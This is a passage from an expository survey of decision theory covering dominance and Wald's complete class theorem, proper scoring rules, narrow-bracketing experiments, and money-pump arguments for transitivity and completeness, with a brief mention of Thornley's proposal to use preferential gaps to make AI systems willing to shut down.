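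| f | 1 | 1 | Never | Option c, strictly |

Someone certain of state 1 expects to lose nothing by choosing e instead of a, but if she gives state 2 any probability, a is better. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, note that game theorists have interpreted beliefs that give every possibility some weight as a sign of caution. So someone who picks e may just be incautious, whereas no beliefs about the states could justify picking c.

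Half of the first result is easy to prove. If a mixture does better than the option under test in every state, the mixture has a higher average whatever the probabilities of the states. At least one option in the mixture must then also have a higher average than the option under test, which is therefore never best.

The other half of the proof starts with an option that no mixture strictly dominates. Each mixture's advantages over this option, one for each state, are the coordinates of a point. These points form a region without dents or holes, and no point in it has all positive coordinates. A flat boundary (a line if there are two states, a plane if there are three) therefore separates the region from the points whose coordinates are all positive. The coefficients in the boundary's equation cannot be negative, and dividing each by their sum turns them into probabilities. Under these probabilities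 no mixture has a positive average advantage, so the option is best. Battigalli proves the same result from the minimax theorem, the theorem used earlier to show why the bookmaker's profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast.

The test has to include mixtures, because otherwise option c would count as undominated even though no probabilities make it best. Cheng and Börgers point out that, with mixtures included, the results show how much an observer can predict about a rational agent from her utilities alone. If the observer knows nothing about her beliefs, he can rule out the dominated options and no others.

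The restriction to finitely many options also matters. For example, someone who can have any finite sum she names cannot avoid choosing a strictly dominated option.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald proved the earlier version from statistics, the complete class theorem, in the 1940s. He studied rules for acting on evidence, which specify what to do after each possible observation, so a person can choose a rule before she observes anything. A rule is admissible if no other rule weakly dominates it. A Bayes rule is one that gives the best average result under some prior, meaning probabilities for the states before the observation.

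According to *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021), Wald showed that in many cases every admissible rule is a Bayes rule. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) gives a sharper version for finitely many states and rules that are mixtures of a finite list, in which the prior can always be chosen to give every state positive probability. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) includes the converse, that with finitely many states any Bayes rule with such a prior is admissible. Together, the two statements are Pearce's result about weak dominance applied to rules instead of single options. With infinitely many states, a prior cannot in general give every state positive probability, and the theorems need further conditions, such as payoffs that vary continuously with the state.

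Suppose a walker's barometer falls on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Her utilities are again 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 5 for carrying one and 0 for getting wet. She has four rules to choose from, apart from mixtures:

| Rule | Average if it rains | Average if it stays dry | Best when the probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.8 or more |
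| Never take it | 0 | 10 | 0.2 or less |
| Take it only if the barometer falls | 4 | 9 | From 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Take it only if the barometer doesn't fall | 1 | 6 | Never |

Of these four rules, the theorem excludes only the perverse one in the last row. The other three are admissible, including never taking an umbrella in a rainforest. To criticise the rainforest rule, someone would have to argue that its user's prior is unreasonable, which a dominance test cannot show.

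In his 2023 post, Thornley describes the complete class theorem as a result about "strictly dominated" policies. By this he means that some other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, which is the standard definition of weak dominance. The theorem would be false if "strictly" had its usual meaning, because nothing strictly dominates option e in the earlier table, yet e is not best under any probabilities that are all above zero.

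### What the payoff table takes for granted

Every entry in the table is a number on a single scale. Any two numbers can be compared, and the ordering is transitive. An agent whose preferences fit the table therefore has complete and transitive preferences before the test begins.

The person with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange can't fill in the table, because different numbers would mean she prefers one fruit and equal numbers would mean she is indifferent. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences can't fill it in either, because one lump of sugar would need a higher number than two, two a higher number than three, and three a higher number than one. Thornley's main objection to using the complete class theorem as a coherence argument is that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. It therefore can't show that agents without them will choose dominated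 options.

Such agents can still recognise some dominated choices. The person with the preferential gap prefers a free apple in any weather to an apple with a one-cent charge in any weather, and she can see this without any numbers. But she has no guarantee that, if no option dominates her choice, some probabilities give it the highest expected utility.

The use of mixtures assumes even more. Replacing a coin toss between 3 and 0 with the number 1.5 treats the agent as an expected utility maximiser whenever the chances are known, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem such an agent satisfies all four of their axioms. The results then show that, to avoid dominated options, she must also choose as if she had probabilities for states whose chances she hasn't been given, such as the weather. They are therefore an argument for having probabilities, but one that already assumes most of expected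 utility theory.

### Scoring forecasts without a bookmaker

A forecast is also a choice among options, so de Finetti could test credences for dominance without any bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that he wanted to avoid bets because a person who anticipates what her opponent thinks may state prices that differ from her real credences.

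De Finetti's second criterion uses the Brier score as a penalty, with the squared gaps for all the events added up instead of averaged. A set of credences fails the test if some other set would receive a lower total in every state. The bettor with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain fails it:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
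| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

De Finetti's proof is geometric. The two credences are the coordinates of a point on a graph. Rain is the point (1, 0), no rain is (0, 1), and the penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the point for the actual outcome. The coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between these two points. The shortest path from (0.6, 0.6) to that line meets it at right angles at (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either end of the line is the squared length of this path, 0.02, plus the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that end, 0.50. Moving the forecast to (0.5, 0.5) therefore reduces the penalty by 0.02 whether or not it rains.

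Coherent credences can't fail the test. If someone's credence in an event is p and she reports x, her expected penalty is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when x equals p. If a set of credences all come from one probability distribution, any other set has a higher expected penalty under that distribution, so no other set can have a lower penalty in every state.

A scoring rule with this property, under which a person minimises her expected penalty only by reporting her actual credence, is called strictly proper. Some plausible rules are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the distance itself instead of its square, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would receive a penalty of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 in either state, and so would 0.5 and 0.5. No pair of credences could receive a penalty below 1 in both states, because any pair's penalties in the two states add up to 2. Even credences of 0.9 and 0.9 would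 therefore not be strictly dominated.

Joel Predd and colleagues extended this result to every continuous strictly proper rule by replacing squared distance in de Finetti's geometric argument with a more general measure called Bregman divergence. One such rule penalises each forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Whatever the weather, the total penalty is about 1.43 for forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, and about 1.39 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5.

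Schervish and colleagues go further by allowing scoring rules that jump at some points and by including conditional forecasts. They prove that the scoring and betting criteria still agree for any strictly proper rules that satisfy mild conditions, if the rival to an incoherent forecast may be a random mixture of forecasts. A single coherent forecast is always enough when the rules are continuous, but when they aren't, there may be no coherent forecast that even weakly dominates a particular incoherent one.

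Betting and scoring therefore pick out the same credences as incoherent, but the consequences differ. In the betting version, the incoherent person is exposed to a sure loss. In the scoring version, she scores worse than she would have with another forecast, and nobody else is involved. The worse score matters only if she cares about accuracy as the rule measures it, or if someone rewards her for her score. The difference in score may also be tiny. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock example, the nearest coherent probabilities would have reduced the model's total penalty by about 0.0004 in every state.

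### Dominated combinations of separate choices

Several choices can each pass the test even though their combination fails it. With the two 60-cent rain tickets, a probability of rain of at least 0.6 would justify buying the first and a probability of at most 0.4 would justify buying the second, but no probability justifies buying both.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1981 that many people choose dominated combinations even when the two gambles have nothing to do with each other. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated their experiment with these two decisions, which participants saw together before choosing:

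- Choose between A, a sure gain of £2.40, and B, a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- Choose between C, a sure loss of £7.50, and D, a 75% chance of losing £10.

Someone who prefers certainty when she stands to gain and prefers a gamble when she stands to lose will pick A and D. She would have done better with the other two:

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain £2.40 | Lose £7.60 |
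| B and C | Gain £2.50 | Lose £7.50 |

Together, B and C have first-order stochastic dominance over A and D, which means that for any sum of money, they give at least as high a chance of ending up with that sum or more, and for some sums a higher chance. Anyone who prefers more money to less, and cares only about the amounts and their probabilities, should prefer B and C. But they do not strictly dominate A and D in the sense used so far, because separate random draws settled B and D. If B fails to pay and D avoids its loss, the person with A and D is £2.40 up while the person with B and C is £7.50 down. If a single draw had settled both gambles, so that B paid exactly when D avoided its loss, B and C would have been 10 pence better in every state.

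In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, as Rabin and Weizsäcker report it, 60% of participants chose the dominated combination for small real stakes and 73% for large hypothetical ones. Rabin and Weizsäcker found lower rates among 190 people, mostly students, at University College London:

| Version | Participants | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Small stakes, real money | 53 | 28% |
| Small stakes, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
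| Stakes 100 times larger, hypothetical | 48 | 54% |
| Small stakes, real money, shown as one choice among the four combinations | 45 | 0% |

The last row is the best evidence about the cause. The options and the money were the same as in the first row, but Rabin and Weizsäcker had added up the payoffs for the participants, and nobody chose the dominated combination.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also surveyed a representative sample of American households, in which 1,130 people made hypothetical choices between gambles. When the same decisions were in hundreds of dollars, 66% of 88 people chose the dominated combination, compared with 6% of 86 people who saw the four combinations laid out. In another pair of decisions, the rate fell from 40% to 3%. In a third pair, the dominated combination gave equal chances of losing $1,000 and breaking even, and the better one gave equal chances of losing $1,000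 and winning $100. Half of the participants chose the dominated combination when they saw two separate decisions, and 29% still chose it when they saw the combined results. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

They use the term narrow bracketing for evaluating each decision on its own, and they prove that it can lead almost anyone to a dominated combination. Their argument uses the risk premium, which is the average winnings a person will give up to avoid a gamble. Option B is worth £2.50 on average, so someone who takes £2.40 instead gives up 10 pence to avoid the risk. Option D is the same gamble with every outcome £10 lower, so it loses £7.50 on average. When she chooses D over C, she accepts that same risk, even though avoiding it would cost her nothing on average. If she reversed both choices, she would face the same risk and be 10 pence better off.

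The same construction works whenever a person's risk premium for some gamble changes after the same sum is added to all its outcomes. Two choices are then enough to produce a dominated combination, which can cost the person any amount smaller than the change in the premium. Only people whose risk premiums never change in this way are safe. Economists call this pattern constant absolute risk aversion. Rabin and Weizsäcker show that even a person who brackets only slightly narrowly, giving almost all the weight to her combined result and very little to each decision on its own, can choose a dominated combination.

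The person in this argument can satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory in each decision, maximising the expected value of the same well-behaved utility function every time. Her mistake is to apply that function to the outcome of each decision separately instead of to their combined outcome, so a tester who examined her choices one by one would find nothing wrong.

A person can make dominated choices without an adversary. The experimenters chose the pairs of gambles, but the result would be the same if one decision came from an insurer and the other from an employer who did not know about each other. Rabin and Weizsäcker do not estimate how often such pairs arise in ordinary life or how much people lose through them. They do point out that a person who brackets narrowly needs to face only one such pair for her choices as a whole to be dominated.

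## Testing cyclic preferences with a sequence of trades

Far fewer people choose a dominated combination of gambles when someone has added up the payoffs for them. But an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money even if it foresees where every choice will lead, though the dean's three offers are not enough to show this.

The candidate prefers contract A (the full professorship) to B (the associate professorship), B to C (the assistant professorship), and C to A. The dean can therefore move him from A to C, then to B and back to A, charging him $20 for each swap.

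Only the last payment matters to the argument. If the first two swaps were free, he would still end up with A−, the full professorship less $20, when he could have kept A without paying. Gustafsson calls this simpler sequence the Standard Money Pump.

### Looking ahead

The candidate loses because he treats each offer as if it were the last. If he knows all three offers in advance, he can use backward induction, which means predicting his later choices and choosing now in the light of those predictions. He starts with the last offer:

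- At the third offer he would hold B and could pay $20 for A. He prefers A− to B, so he would pay.
- At the second offer he would hold C. Swapping it for B would lead to A−. He prefers C to A, and so presumably to A−, so he would refuse.
- At the first offer he holds A. Swapping it for C would leave him with C, which he prefers, so he accepts.

He stops at C and pays nothing. If the dean charges $20 for every swap, he reasons the same way and pays once, for a contract he thinks is worth the money.

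Having a goal is not enough to protect him. Suppose he sets out to get B and accepts the first two swaps. Once he holds B, the dean offers him A for $20. He prefers A− to B, so he pays unless he predicted this at the start.

Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump in 2000 that works even on people who use backward induction. The dean makes exactly three offers, repeating any that the candidate refuses, so refusing no longer guarantees that the candidate keeps A. If he refuses the first swap, he can predict that he will accept the next two and end up with B. If he accepts it, he can predict that he will accept the other two and end up with A−. He prefers A− to B, so he makes all three trades.

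This argument assumes that he would trust himself to choose well even after a mistake. In Gustafsson's counterexample, the candidate expects that he would behave oddly and stay at C if he accepted the first swap, but would end up with B if he refused it. He prefers B to C, so he refuses. Accepting would be a mistake, so he expects odd behaviour from himself only after a mistake, which seems reasonable.

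### Paying at the first offer

The Upfront Money Pump in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem. The candidate again starts with A and knows all the offers. The dean stops making offers as soon as the candidate accepts one.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to keep A | A− | B, because he would accept offer 2 | Pays |
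| 2. Swap A for B, free | B | C, because he would accept offer 3 | Would accept |
| 3. Swap A for C, free | C | A | Would accept |

He reasons from the bottom row to the top. He prefers C to A, so he would accept offer 3. Refusing offer 2 would therefore get him C, and he prefers B to C, so he would accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 would therefore get him B, and he prefers A− to B, so he accepts offer 1 and pays the dean $20 for a contract that was already his.

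Someone with transitive preferences would never pay. She would work backward and see that if she refuses offer 1, she will end up with whichever of the three contracts she likes best, which is at least as good as A. The candidate pays because he knows he would otherwise trade A away and end up with something he likes less than A−.

To reach this result, he needs to trust himself only at offers he can reach without making a mistake. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that refusing offer 1 is not a mistake, so he still trusts himself at offer 2. If refusing offer 2 were not a mistake either, he would expect to choose sensibly at offer 3 and take C. But then refusing offer 2 would get him C instead of B, which is a mistake. He would therefore take B at offer 2. He knows this at offer 1, so he sees that refusing to pay would get him B instead of A−, which is also a mistake.

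The method works for a cycle of any length. The dean first offers to let the candidate pay to keep what he has, then offers each of the other options in turn. The loss can also be of any size. In a version that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call ruinous, the offers, listed from last to first, are C for 1 cent, B for 2 cents, A for 3 cents, and so on up to A for $1,000,000.02. If a one-cent difference in price never changes the candidate's preferences, he accepts the first offer and pays the million dollars, so the dean makes only one of the just over 100 million offers he has to plan.

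### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson relies on a further premise, the Principle of Unexploitability, to conclude from the candidate's payment that something is wrong with his preferences. Suppose an agent knows what offers are coming and could keep X by following a plan of refusing them all. If the agent prefers X to a souring of X, then under this principle it is irrational for the agent to follow a plan that leaves it with the souring. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether being exploitable shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

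The argument also needs several assumptions about the agent and the offers:

- A small enough payment leaves a preference standing. If the candidate prefers A to B, he also prefers A with some small charge to B. Otherwise he could escape by never being willing to pay. If even the smallest coin is too much, the dean can charge him a small chance of losing a coin. The dean then profits only sometimes, but still risks nothing.
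- Only what lies ahead matters. At offer 3, the candidate compares C with A and ignores what he refused earlier. Defenders of resolute choice, which means carrying out an earlier plan against one's present preferences, reject this assumption.
- The agent trusts its later rationality, at least at points it can reach without a mistake.
- Refusing every offer is an available plan, in the sense that the agent could intentionally carry it out.
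- The preferences stay the same throughout. A candidate who gives up his cyclic preferences to avoid paying has, in Gustafsson's view, conceded the point.

Several philosophers have challenged the assumption that the plan of refusing every offer is available. At offer 1 the candidate can decide to refuse everything, but he can't make his later self turn down C. If he can't ensure that he keeps A, paying $20 for it may be the best he can do. Gustafsson agrees that paying makes sense given the preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves, since they are the only reason the candidate can't rely on himself to keep A.

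Brian Hedden offers a different defence, based on the prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither is irrational, so perhaps a person's earlier and later selves can also produce a bad result together without being irrational. Gustafsson replies that the prisoners fail because they want different things. The candidate has the same preferences at every offer, and his later self knows what his earlier self did, so he should have no trouble cooperating with himself.

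A tester must also check that the preferences really form a cycle and that someone could make the offers. In an example from John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He may have the last preference because he thinks staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. In that case "staying at home" covers two different outcomes, one of which involves being a coward, and his preferences don't form a cycle. But if any difference in circumstances could count as a difference in outcome, no pattern of choices could show that preferences are cyclic. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational not to be indifferent between them.

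*A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014) describes a pump that does not need backward induction. In its example, a woman prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. A vendor offers her strawberry for her vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. She prefers to make each trade whatever she does about the other two. If she makes all three, she again has a pint of each but has paid the fee.

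This pump works on fewer people. It requires her preferences between flavours to stay the same however many pints she has, so it would not work on someone whose preferences became transitive once she had two pints. It also can't use goods that come one at a time, like the candidate's job. Her choices must not affect one another either. If accepting the first trade would cause her to accept them all, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse. Dougherty suggests that the choices are independent if they don't change her preferences and she decides only by her preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that this is enough, because an early choice might make her less rational later.

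### Dominated plans without exploitation

An agent with cyclic preferences can also do worse than it might have done without giving anyone a reliable profit. In the Three-Way Money Pump, which John Cantwell devised in 2002, the candidate first decides which of three pairs of contracts to choose from:

| Pair | He takes | What he could have had instead |
|---|---|---|
| A for $20, or B free | A− | A free, from the bottom row |
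| B for $20, or C free | B− | B free, from the top row |
| C for $20, or A free | C− | C free, from the middle row |

Whichever pair he picks, he pays $20 for a contract he could have had for nothing by picking another pair, so he has followed a dominated plan.

But the dean can't count on a free gain. If the candidate starts with A and ends with A−, the dean has made $20 at no cost. If he ends with C−, the dean has made $20 but must provide a different post that pays $1,000 more. The candidate has then also gained by his own standards, since he prefers C− to A. The dean can't tell from the candidate's cyclic preferences which pair he will pick. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore reject this set-up as an exploitation scheme.

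*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes an earlier case in which nobody gains anything. Translated into contracts, the candidate holds A, and the dean offers to swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A plus $20. A refusal ends the offers. The candidate prefers C to A plus $20, so he would refuse the last swap. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B to C, so he would refuse that too. Accepting the first would leave him with B, and he prefers A to B, so he refuses at once and keeps A. If he had accepted all three swaps, he would have ended up with A and $20.

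Both of these cases lead to a dominated plan, but Gustafsson thinks that following one isn't enough to show that preferences are irrational, because some infinite sequences of offers leave even people with faultless preferences no way to avoid it. This is why the Upfront Money Pump is needed.

### Infinite sequences of offers

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a man who has just arrived in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Otherwise he stays in Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of his day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day there, and he accepts again. God repeats the offer at the end of each day and the man always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell.

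If a day in Heaven counts as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0, and a refusal ends the offers, then accepting n deals and stopping gives him a total of 2n − n = n. Accepting one more deal before stopping would always have been better, but never stopping is the worst plan. Every plan is therefore worse than some other plan, even though there is nothing wrong with wanting more good days and fewer bad ones.

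Gustafsson accepts that such a man must forgo a sure benefit, but denies that he must end up with the disaster. His argument is about a pump with the same structure, in which the offers are growing sums of money and someone who never stops has to give it all back and pay extra. The same reasoning applies to the man in Purgatory. Suppose rationality required him to accept every deal. On the first evening he would predict that if he accepted, he would accept all the later deals too and end up in Hell forever. If he refused, he would end up in Purgatory, which is better. So he should refuse, which contradicts the supposition.

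This shows only that accepting every deal can't be required. To show that it isn't even permitted, Gustafsson adds a more cautious rule, which forbids an option if one of the results it could rationally lead to is worse than every result the alternative could rationally lead to. If accepting every deal were permitted, accepting the first could lead to Hell forever. The rule would then forbid accepting the first deal, which again contradicts the assumption.

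Gustafsson only sketches what such a person should do instead. He suggests walking away at the start, because a plan to stop after a thousand deals would look arbitrary at the thousandth, when there would be just as much reason to go on. If the man walked away, he would miss out on many days in Heaven, but nobody would have exploited him.

In a harder case from Arntzenius and colleagues, refusing one offer does not end the series. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she decides on all of them within an hour. She may keep whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden. Suppose the pieces are a half, a quarter, an eighth of the apple and so on, and her utility is the fraction she eats, minus 10 if she is expelled. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking the first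 adds 0.5, taking the second adds 0.25, and taking any later piece also adds something. But taking them all gives her 1 − 10 = −9, while taking none gives her 0.

What Eve should do depends on how her choices affect one another. If she can bind herself to a plan, she can commit to taking a large finite number of pieces, though no number is best. If she can't, but believes that taking the first piece would lead her to take them all and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she is certain that her choices don't influence later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do and can only add a piece to Eve's total. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve suffers because she can't bind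 herself, not because she was irrational.

Meacham (2010) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*. On Meacham's view, if a decision rule leads people to disaster when they can't bind themselves, that can count against the rule.

Gustafsson mentions Arntzenius and colleagues' conclusion and replies that his argument does not assume that people can bind themselves or influence their later choices. But it does assume that a refusal ends the series, whereas Eve is still offered the later pieces after she refuses one. If she expects to take all the later pieces, refusing the first one won't keep her in the Garden, so she has no reason to refuse it and no contradiction follows.

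If the apple is replaced with payments of 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, and the expulsion with a $10 fine, someone who takes every payment loses $9 that she could have kept by refusing them all. So if Arntzenius and colleagues are right about Eve, an expected-utility maximiser can be exploited, and the Principle of Unexploitability also rules out too much. Gustafsson could reply that no rational person would be certain that her choices have no influence on one another, or he could limit the principle to finite sequences. But then he could no longer use infinite sequences as a reason to reject the weaker standard. In a finite sequence, an expected-utility maximiser who looks ahead never follows a dominated plan, so the Three-Way Money Pump would then count against cyclic preferences too.

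### Refusing to end up with a souring

The candidate in the Upfront Money Pump might refuse to pay for what he already has. Gustafsson attributes a worked-out version of this defence, called self-regulation, to Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016). A self-regulating agent first asks which results it would choose if it could pick directly from all of them. It then avoids, if it can, any step that might lead to any other result.

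Someone with cyclic preferences has trouble choosing at all, because for each of A, A−, B and C, he prefers one of the others. One solution is to rule out an option only if he prefers some other option both to it and to everything he likes less than it. This rules out only A−, because the candidate prefers A both to A− and to B, the only contract he likes less than A−. Self-regulation therefore requires him to refuse offer 1, so he ends up with one of the three contracts and pays nothing.

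Gustafsson mainly replies that the proof by contradiction still applies. If the candidate would choose rationally later, refusing offer 1 gets him B, and he prefers A− to B. According to Gustafsson, Ahmed answers that even if this makes self-regulating agents irrational, they still avoid exploitation. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant because he is asking whether rationality rules out cyclic preferences. But Ahmed's point matters more to someone who wants to know whether an agent will lose money.

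Gustafsson also constructs a pump that works against self-regulating agents. Suppose a draw will give the candidate A, B or C, each with probability one third. Before the draw, the dean offers to leave him alone for $20. If he refuses, the dean will offer him a swap for $40 after the draw: C if he has drawn A, A if he has drawn B, or B if he has drawn C. Suppose his preferences are strong enough that he would accept any of these swaps.

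Refusing to pay the $20 therefore gives him an equal chance of each contract, less $40, while paying gives him the same chances, less only $20. He would prefer the draw with no charge, but he can't rely on himself to refuse the swap afterwards, so both of his options lead to an outcome he would not choose directly. Self-regulation forbids taking such an option only when he can avoid it, so it doesn't forbid paying the $20.

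This pump works only if the candidate takes the swap after the draw, so the result still depends on how he makes decisions as well as on what he prefers. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps and prove that behaviour can meet this definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Gustafsson notes that they suggest an idea similar to self-regulation. Before predicting that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay, a tester therefore also needs to know how the agent chooses when it faces a sequence of offers.

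## Testing the other axioms: forced, permitted and merely possible losses

If the candidate with cyclic preferences looks ahead and follows his preferences at each offer, he has to pay the dean. A pump like this is forcing, because the agent's preferences require every step towards the loss. In a non-forcing pump, such as the simplest one for Completeness, the agent's preferences permit every step but don't require them all.

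### A preferential gap and two trades

Someone who can't compare an apple with an orange holds an apple, A. She knows that a grocer will make her up to two offers:

```
Offer 1: swap the apple for an orange?
├─ No  → A  (the apple)
└─ Yes → Offer 2: swap the orange for the apple and pay one cent?
         ├─ No  → B  (the orange)
         └─ Yes → A− (the apple, less one cent)
```

She prefers A to A−, but she has a preferential gap between each of them and B, the orange. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A. But she doesn't prefer A− to the orange, so she may just as well keep the orange. Then the grocer has only exchanged an orange for an apple, which he may not have wanted to do. Gustafsson therefore thinks non-forcing pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes.

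### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley answers this pump with a policy under which the agent never chooses an option she strictly disprefers to one she has already turned down. She turned down A in the first swap, so she won't take A−. She keeps the orange, and doing so is compatible with all her preferences.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions:

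- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance what trades it will be offered.
- It can use backward induction.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent that looks ahead turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. It would not have turned down A if it preferred A to both. Now suppose the policy rules out B because the agent prefers A to B, leaving only C, even though the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C. It therefore prefers A to both options and would not have turned A down, which contradicts the initial assumption.

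Thornley concludes that the policy protects an agent from every possible money pump for Completeness. But as he words it, the policy constrains her only after she has turned something down. Suppose the grocer first offers to go away for one cent and, if she refuses, offers a free swap of her apple for an orange. If she is certain that she would accept the swap, her first choice is between keeping the apple minus one cent (A−) and ending up with the orange (B). She has a gap between those and hasn't turned anything down yet, so neither her preferences nor the policy stops her from paying one cent for an apple she could have kept for free. To be safe, she needs a rule that compares whole plans.

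Sami Petersen proposes such a rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent chooses among the plans that are acceptable at the time, avoiding any that was earlier strictly worse than another. In the grocer's second scheme, paying the cent is worse than refusing everything, so she rules it out at the start. In his first scheme, she keeps the orange because A− was worse than A when she began. The rule uses the past only to choose among plans that are still acceptable, so it never requires her to act against her preferences.

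Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump does either. The proofs don't need full transitivity. They assume only that the agent never has a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, in which it strictly prefers the last to the first. Given that assumption, Petersen reaches these results for finite decision trees:

- When there is no uncertainty, even an agent that never looks ahead is unexploitable.
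- An agent that uses the new rule to choose the best-looking plan at each step, without predicting its later choices, is opportunistic. This also holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- An agent that combines the rule with backward induction is opportunistic even without that last condition. Backward induction without the rule's check on earlier options is not enough.

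An agent who follows the rule may start to look as if her preferences were complete. Suppose she swaps her apple for an orange, believing that the trading is over, and the grocer then surprises her by offering A−. Petersen's extension of the rule to surprises requires her to keep the orange, just as if she preferred it to A−. Petersen proves that this effect is limited when her options form two groups, apples with various charges and oranges with various charges, and she can compare options only within a group. Her choice between at least two options, such as the free apple and the free orange, then always stays arbitrary.

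A reader commenting on the post objected that the agent acts as though it had complete preferences once it has picked a plan. Petersen thinks what matters is which plans were acceptable at the start. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it walks towards the hay, but it could just as well have walked towards the water. The disagreement matters for Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to make AI systems willing to shut down.

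### A forcing pump for Completeness

Gustafsson agrees that a rational person would escape the two-trade pump, but he thinks she would do so by refusing the first swap. He argues that ending up with A− when she could have kept A is irrational, so at least one of her two choices was a mistake. The second wasn't, because by then she could no longer get the apple for free and didn't prefer the orange to A−, so the first must have been. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she does afterwards, so accepting the orange was a mistake even if she would have kept it.

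He generalises this into a cautious form of backward induction, which forbids an option that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better. This protects her from the first pump but makes her pay in another. She again starts with an apple, and the grocer stops making offers once she accepts one.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | What she does |
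|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay 1 cent to keep the apple | Apple, less 1 cent | Apple, less 2 cents, or the orange | Pays |
| 2. Pay 2 cents to keep the apple | Apple, less 2 cents | Orange, because she would accept offer 3 | Might do either |
| 3. Swap the apple for an orange, free | Orange | Apple, or orange less 1 cent | Would accept |
| 4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay 1 cent | Orange, less 1 cent | Apple | Might do either |

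She reasons from the bottom row to the top. Refusing offer 3 might leave her with an orange she had paid for, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to a free orange, so, being cautious, she accepts. Refusing offer 1 might cost her two cents, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the apple less one cent, so she accepts that too and pays for an apple she already had. If her gaps persist when the charges are larger, a longer series of offers can cost her a large sum.

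Under Thornley's policy, this reasoning fails at offer 4. She would already have turned down a free orange, so she would not pay for one and would keep the apple. She also would not pay two cents at offer 2 after refusing to pay one. If she refused offer 1, she would therefore get a free apple or a free orange, so being cautious now means refusing it.

Gustafsson denies that rationality could require her to follow such a policy. At offer 4, she must choose between an apple and an orange that costs one cent. Her only reason for planning not to pay for an orange was that she could have had one for free, and she no longer can. So he sees nothing irrational in her paying for it.

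Gustafsson and Thornley can both be right. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent need not follow the policy, while Thornley needs only the claim that an agent can follow it and has good reason to. As with cyclic preferences, a tester therefore also needs to know how the agent chooses, in this case whether it takes account of the options it has turned down. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the exploitation argument for Completeness works as a guide to modelling advanced AI, but doesn't defend that view.

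Gustafsson also relies on Completeness in his argument for Transitivity. Suppose a coffee drinker judges coffee only by taste. She is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Her preferences violate Transitivity without forming a cycle, so the dean's pump doesn't work on her. Gustafsson uses small charges to turn such preferences into a cycle. For example, she may prefer three lumps for two cents to one lump for free, one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, and two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents. She has the last two preferences because she is indifferent between the amounts of sugar and so prefers the option that is a cent cheaper. If she had gaps instead of indifference, she might not prefer the cheaper option.

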